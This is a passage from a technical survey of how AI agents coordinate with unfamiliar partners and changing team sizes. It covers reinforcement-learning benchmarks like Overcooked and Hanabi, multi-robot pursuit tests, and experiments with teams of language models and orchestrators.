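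These results don't show that modelling teammates stops being useful in large teams, because the strangers in the largest task were easier to play with. In the five-agent battle, VDN teams scored 17.2 out of 20 by themselves but 8.8 when mixed with MAPPO agents. In the ten-agent battle, the scores were 19.9 and 16.5.

With strangers from teams trained from new random seeds, both POAM and IPPO did worse than with familiar strangers. POAM still beat IPPO clearly in the same three tasks and narrowly in the other two. However, the strangers in any one test game all came from the same team. If each of the five teams counts as one kind of stranger, the tests with ten agents covered 45 of the 2,001 possible mixes. Team size was also fixed within each task, so POAM learned to handle a changing number of strangers but not a changing team size.

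### Equal training budgets

A new method often looks better than an old one because its developers have spent more time on it. *JaxAHT* reduces this problem by using faster software and tuning each method with equal effort. On one graphics card, the software can train 300 copies of a teammate-modelling agent in about two hours, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the earlier software. This speed made it practical to try up to 140 settings for each method on each task and pick the best ones using a separate set of teammates.

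The benchmark uses five tasks: two versions of a foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. Each learner plays with one test teammate at a time. The teammates include hand-written programs, trained agents and, in some games, policies based on records of human play. A low score might mean only that the teammate is weak, so the researchers divide each score by the best score any agent has achieved with that teammate.

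One comparison covers PPO, which learns with varied partners but has no component for modelling them, and two methods that do model them, LIAM and MeLIBA. LIAM is the same method as the solo-trained version of POAM. All three methods trained for 30 million steps, or 60 million in the harder kitchen.

| Game | Effect of modelling the teammate |
|---|---|
| Foraging | Little or none |
| Small Hanabi | Markedly lower scores |
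| Overcooked | MeLIBA well ahead of PPO; LIAM ahead in one of the two kitchens |

The researchers suggest that modelling helps in Overcooked because partners take different roles there, such as fetching onions or delivering dishes, and the right response depends heavily on the partner's role. PPO's memory of past observations may be enough in the other games. The extra prediction task may even interfere with learning to score points.

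In another comparison, *JaxAHT* gave each of seven methods for producing training partners 195 million steps, or 390 million in the harder kitchen. No method was best everywhere. FCP was among the three strongest, although it is one of the simplest and several of the others aim to fix its weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may not have controlled computing as carefully. Training with varied partners still works under a fair comparison, but many of the claimed improvements to it no longer show an advantage.

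To find the best possible score with each teammate in the benchmark, the researchers trained a specialist agent with that teammate alone. Surprisingly, agents trained with a varied population sometimes did better than the specialists. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to avoid training separately for every team, since practice with easier partners may help an agent learn to play with a difficult one. But the specialists trained for only 10 million steps, and some might have caught up with more training.

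### Adapting from a record of past games

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input without changing their weights. *In-context reinforcement learning* is meant to do the same for a network that receives a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, so that it plays better as the record grows. If this worked with strangers, one network could adapt to each new partner over a few games.

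Jing and colleagues tested this in a two-player version of Overcooked in which agents see only part of the kitchen. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. They recorded agents learning to play with 80 trained partners and used the recordings to train two kinds of network. *Algorithm distillation* (AD) imitates the whole learning process, including the early mistakes, so that the network might learn how to improve. The *decision-pretrained transformer* (DPT) learns to predict what an agent would do at the end of that process. They also tried AMAGO, which trains a network to maximise rewards rather than imitate actions.

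The test used 20 partners that followed hand-written rules, five from each of four families. The table gives average scores and includes an agent that acts at random for comparison.

| Kitchens | Random | AD | DPT | AMAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Two new | 8.0 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The networks did about as well as random play in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. The positive scores came mostly from the partners' work. One of the four partner families can prepare dishes by itself, and a random agent scored 35 to 40 points with it in four of the six familiar kitchens. In another kitchen, AD and DPT averaged −7.9 and −15.9 points, while the random agent scored zero because it never delivered a wrong dish.

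Over 100 games with the same partner, the networks scored hardly better in the last 20 than in the first 20. Larger networks helped only modestly, and information about the partner's actions gave mixed results. Extending the record from five games to 100 didn't fix the worst results either.

The test partners typically chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of the situations the researchers checked. When Jing and colleagues used new partners trained the same way as the training partners, scores were somewhat better, but the networks still didn't adapt much during play.

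The number of possible groups can't explain this failure, because the networks struggled even when each test paired them with just one stranger. In teams of four, by contrast, the 80 training partners could form 88,560 groups.

### New partners in new places

*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of robots with new partners, new surroundings and changing team sizes. The robots chase targets twice as fast as themselves, so they have to work together to trap them.

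The HOLA method keeps a growing population of policies, measures how well groups of different sizes play together, and uses the results to calculate a form of Shapley value for each policy. New agents then train most often with the policies that contribute least. If three policies have values of 4, 2 and 1, the training program picks them with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Because HOLA scores whole groups, it can represent cases where three robots succeed only together. However, there are many groups to score. In the paper's algorithm, each round tests the new agents with every subset of the stored policies that would complete a team. With one new agent and 20 stored policies, that is 190 groups for teams of three and 4,845 for teams of five. Elsewhere the paper describes sampling the partners, which would take fewer tests.

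In the main simulated test, one trained drone and two strangers chased two targets. The strangers came from a pool of four policies, which can form at most ten different pairs, so 150 games were enough to cover them all. HOLA succeeded in 82% of games, FCP in 72%, and MAPPO in no more than 40%.

Most of that lead disappeared when the obstacles were also in new places. Over 150 games each, HOLA succeeded in 44.0% and its closest rival, an older population-based method, in 42.67%, a difference of two games. Each method also had only three training runs, and the paper doesn't state whether they all received the same amount of training. Given *JaxAHT*'s results, this is a good reason to be cautious about the larger lead too.

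Li and colleagues also let robots join and leave during a chase. HOLA had the highest capture rate with both drones and four-legged robots, and the trained policies worked on real robots without further training. With the four-legged robots, it captured 57.2% of targets in familiar layouts and 62.6% in new ones, about 6 to 10 percentage points more than MAPPO. The new layouts were no harder, since they had three obstacles instead of one, which gave the robots more places to corner a target, and most methods did better in them. The paper describes the teams only as ranging from small to larger, so the results don't show how performance changes with each added stranger.

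## Do teams of language models generalise to new sizes and partners?

Most of the agents discussed so far started with random networks and had to learn everything, including how to signal to one another, by playing together. Language models have already learned from enormous amounts of text, so two models that have never worked together share a language and a broad knowledge of the world. They can read the same rules, and a new team member can describe its abilities in a sentence.

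Language models can coordinate without a great deal of joint training. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three in ALEM, a survival game in which some jobs need several players at once. On the hardest setting, three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward without any training in the game. The best agents trained from scratch earned 17.6% after a billion steps. Gemini's score fell to 5.3% when the copies couldn't send messages, so most of its score depended on communication. Most other models did much worse, and the average for all 13 models was 6.9%.

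### Training in teams of four

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model in teams of four and tested them in teams of up to sixteen. The agents have no leader, roles or turns. Each works on its own copy of the task and can message one teammate or all of them at any time. Recipients choose whether to read a message. Agents get random names in every episode, so they can't learn a convention such as "agent 3 always collects the answers".

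All members receive the same reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{T}{NL}\right)$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one agent solves the problem and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the number of tokens the team generates, and $NL$ is the total allowance for $N$ agents with $L$ tokens each. A team that succeeds using half its allowance therefore earns 0.875, whatever its size.

Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and the learning signal for team $g$ compares its reward with those of all eight:

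$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the eight rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. If three teams succeed, each using half its allowance, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so the signal is 1.29 for the successful teams and −0.77 for the others. Each team's signal applies to every token its members generated.

This method gives a pointless message in a successful team as much credit as the decisive one, whereas C3 uses replays to work out what each message contributed. But pointless messages also occur in failed teams, so their credit tends to cancel out over many problems. Training with four agents and then using more avoids the noisier learning signal of a large team, but this only helps if what the agents learn still works in the larger team.

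### Combining private information

In one task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any member submits a list of all the numbers in ascending order. With four agents, teams succeeded 93% of the time after training. Teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts reached 35%, and teams whose members were each rewarded only for their own answers reached 13%.

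Individual rewards failed because sending a number helps only the other agents. Agents learned to wait for their teammates to write first, and many never sent their own number. Late in training, silent agents gave the correct answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent something, even though silence made the team less likely to succeed. With a shared reward, agents had no reason to withhold their numbers. By the end of training, in about 80% of teams, every agent sent its number to everyone exactly once.

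Jha and colleagues explain why this task is harder for larger teams. To get the full list, an agent in a team of $N$ needs $N-1$ successful transfers, each of which involves sending, reading and correctly recording a number. If each transfer succeeds independently with probability $q$, the agent gets the full list with probability $q^{N-1}$. For $q = 0.95$, this is 86% with four agents and 46% with sixteen. To stay at 86% with sixteen agents, each transfer would have to succeed 99% of the time.

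The team needs only one agent with the full list, so its chance of success is at most

$$\min\left(1,\; N q^{N-1}\right)$$

This bound eventually falls exponentially as the team grows, but for $q = 0.95$ it stays at 1 until there are 89 agents, so it doesn't rule out success with sixteen. If every transfer were independent, at least one of sixteen agents would almost certainly hear from everyone.

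In practice, an agent that fails to send its number affects all its teammates at once. Suppose each agent fails to send 5% of the time and nothing else goes wrong. An agent that fails to send still receives the others' numbers, and the team succeeds if only one agent fails, but not if two or more do. A team of four then succeeds 99% of the time, and a team of sixteen succeeds 81% of the time.

The number of situations an agent might face also grows exponentially with team size. In a team of $N$ agents, its inbox can be in $2^{N-1}$ states, depending on which teammates have written. That is 8 states with four agents and 32,768 with sixteen. The rule "wait until every teammate has written" covers them all, so the agent doesn't have to learn a separate response to each. But an agent trained only in teams of four might instead learn to wait for three messages, which would fail in any larger team.

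The trained agents seem to have learned skills that generalise, at least in part. In teams of eight, they solved about 55% of problems, compared with about 2% for agents trained by imitation. In teams of twelve, they led both alternatives by 18 percentage points, but every method performed poorly with sixteen agents.

This decline is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. If each number had the same chance of error regardless of team size, 93% success with four agents would imply about 87% with eight. Each agent in a larger team has to read more messages with the same token allowance, and none had practised tracking more than three teammates. Late in training with four agents, most failures happened because an agent that had received every number copied one incorrectly. Longer lists probably make such mistakes more common.

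### Dividing up a search

In the other task, agents look for an exit in a branching maze with 27 possible locations. Any agent can find it alone, so the fair comparison is with the same number of agents searching independently. If each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For $p = 1/3$, this is 80% with four agents and 96% with eight. A team that communicates has to beat a baseline that rises quickly with the number of agents.

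| Agents | Communicating team's lead over independent agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

With four agents, the communicating teams succeeded 89.6% of the time and the independent agents 80.2%. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference with six agents was. In larger groups, even independent agents nearly always found the exit.

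Messages helped because copies of one model tend to search in the same order. Without messages, teams did much worse when the exit was behind the third door on the list than when it was behind the first, but the exit's position made little difference when agents could announce which branch they were taking.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. Before it began, the agents imitated scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends, and this alone brought teams of four to 84.9%. Without these demonstrations, communicating teams reached only 13.5%, slightly below the 15.1% for independent agents. Rewarding each agent only when it found the exit itself worked as well as the shared reward, because an agent benefits directly from its teammates' reports.

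These results cover two tasks, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and one training run for each condition. The researchers didn't train teams of eight or sixteen for comparison, so we don't know how much of the decline in larger teams comes from the lack of retraining and how much from the harder task.

### Working with a copy or with another model

Since the agents in *s³* are copies, its experiments don't show what happens when team members differ. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, and paired some of them with other models. The task was to find a route through a 6×6 maze. Each agent had a map with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could write their messages however they liked. The score is the fraction of the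 shortest route completed, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone with both maps. GPT-4.1 mini could solve such mazes alone, but two copies reached the goal in only 1% of runs. Some failures came from simple misunderstandings. In one pair of Grok 3 agents, one gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start and goal were on the diagonal, where both readings give the same position, so the agents didn't notice the problem immediately.

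The next table gives average scores for four models from different companies. The model on the left sends the first message.

| First to write | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

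Pairs of different models average 0.74, and pairs of copies of the same model average 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for most of this difference, because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't interpret. Without Sonnet, the averages are 0.75 and 0.74. For these models, working with another company's model was no harder on average than working with a copy, and the main loss came from having to work with any partner at all. In Hanabi, by contrast, conventionally trained agents often scored far lower with strangers than with their training partners.

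The score also depended on which model wrote first. Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 scored 0.82 when Grok started and 0.66 when GPT-4.1 did. The second model tended to imitate the first one's style, even when the second was stronger and would have set out a clear coordinate system if it had started. A single opening message from a strong model, o3, substantially improved the results of two weaker models, although o3 had seen only half the maze. o3 helped less the longer the weaker models had been exchanging messages before it joined.

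These models are now old, and the strongest one tested, GPT-5, had almost no room to improve. Two copies of it scored 0.99 and reached the goal in 97% of runs.

### Two "natural" conventions

Sharing a language helps less when agents can't discuss what their signals mean. In Cat & Dog, a game used by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light for free, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (Either player can also end the game early for 1 point or less.)

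Partners who have agreed on what the light means score 10 points. If strangers have to guess, they are wrong half the time and average 0. Strangers should therefore remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5 points, much as they should choose the 0.9-point lever in the lever game.

Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched it on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each justified its reading as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, even though it had no consistent convention to rely on.

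More capable models aren't reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving all the models a short written statement of general principles for coordination was more effective, and they then removed the wall consistently. Such a statement has to be shared in advance, but it doesn't have to be written for a specific game.

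The code-writing agents that Chirra and colleagues tested were much better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners, and policies written by models from different companies were also compatible. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, policies from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0 points when paired with each other, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play.

GPT-5.6 Sol also did well here, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. In the Overcooked V2 layout where conventional agents scored 36 with strangers, its policies scored 174 when paired with policies from other runs. These agents could test and revise their code before meeting a partner, which probably helped.

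### Mixed teams

In larger teams, mixing models can help or hurt, depending on the task. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams of three in ALEM. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with two copies of itself. All six teams coordinated worse, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six did better on the game's other tasks, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points.

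One team consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models. When each model played with copies of itself, their coordination scores averaged 11.9%. Together they scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. Role assignment therefore matters here, as it did for planners and solvers. This evidence is early because it comes from six teams with ten or twenty games each.

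Mixing looks more useful when agents work on the same question and then vote or debate. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them contributes little. The results in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fit a formula in which $N$ agents are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + c\,(N-1)}$$

independent ones. The constant $c$ would be 0 if the agents' contributions were fully independent and 1 if they were completely redundant. As the team grows, its effective size approaches $1/c$. The table gives the effective size of a debating team of thirty.

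| Benchmark | One model family | Three model families |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic problems) | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.15 | 1.27 |

Mixing families helps on all three benchmarks, but even then thirty agents are worth fewer than three independent ones.

Other experiments found larger benefits. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed teams of four or more agents beat the best single model on formal logic problems, by up to 14.28 percentage points with eight agents. *AgentFugue* (2026) started with one model and added three others one at a time, while all of them shared notes. Every model's results improved, and the weaker models improved most.

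A mixed team may also do better only because it costs more to run, so *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares mixed teams with same-model teams of equal cost. Some mixed teams still did better, but certain pairs did worse than their same-model equivalents on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

These results suggest that differences between models help when the team needs independent opinions and hurt when members must coordinate their actions. If so, an operator can't choose a good mixture of models without considering the task.

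The operator also cannot test every mixture. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) measures in advance how good each model is, how much its errors overlap with the others' and how much its predictions differ from theirs. It then builds the team greedily, at each step adding the model that most improves the combined score. Choosing five models from twenty this way takes 90 comparisons, rather than a test of each of the 15,504 possible teams. Across several benchmarks, the chosen teams consistently beat teams chosen for individual quality alone. But measurements made outside a team could miss problems that appear only when its members interact, such as a planner that bypasses its solver.

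### Letting a model choose the team

Another approach is to train one model, called an *orchestrator*, to put together a team for each task. It divides the work, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The other agents usually stay unchanged and don't need to coordinate directly, so the orchestrator does most of the adapting to a new team.

Several systems from 2026 do this in different ways:

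- The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) receives a profile of each available agent, listing its capabilities, cost and tools. It can run independent parts of a task in parallel and start another round of work if the results aren't good enough.
- *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator to choose between workers of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which it can mix within one team.
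- *AOrchestra* (2026) trains its orchestrator to imitate expert examples of dividing up tasks. It improves the choice of model for each part separately, by revising the orchestrator's instructions to balance quality against cost.

A profile in *E³-Orch* plays the same role as a capability vector. Adding a new agent requires only a new profile, but the orchestrator still has to infer what that profile implies for the task. It has an advantage over Mahajan and colleagues' predators because it had already learned what many of the words mean before it was trained as an orchestrator.

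The largest reported teams come from companies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose trained orchestrator can direct up to 100 agents, and K2.6, which raised the limit to 300. According to Chirra and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. These figures show that very large teams can operate, but not how much worse a smaller team would have done.

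An orchestrator also has to learn when more agents or more work would no longer help. Zhang surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

Rewards can also push an orchestrator towards a particular team size. In Avalon-M1, a lead agent hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can dismiss them. Jha and colleagues point out that training penalises the lead agent for hiring fewer agents than the budget allows, so a large team doesn't necessarily mean the task needed one. They also report that a single agent given the same number of tokens recovers about three-fifths of Avalon-M1's gain.
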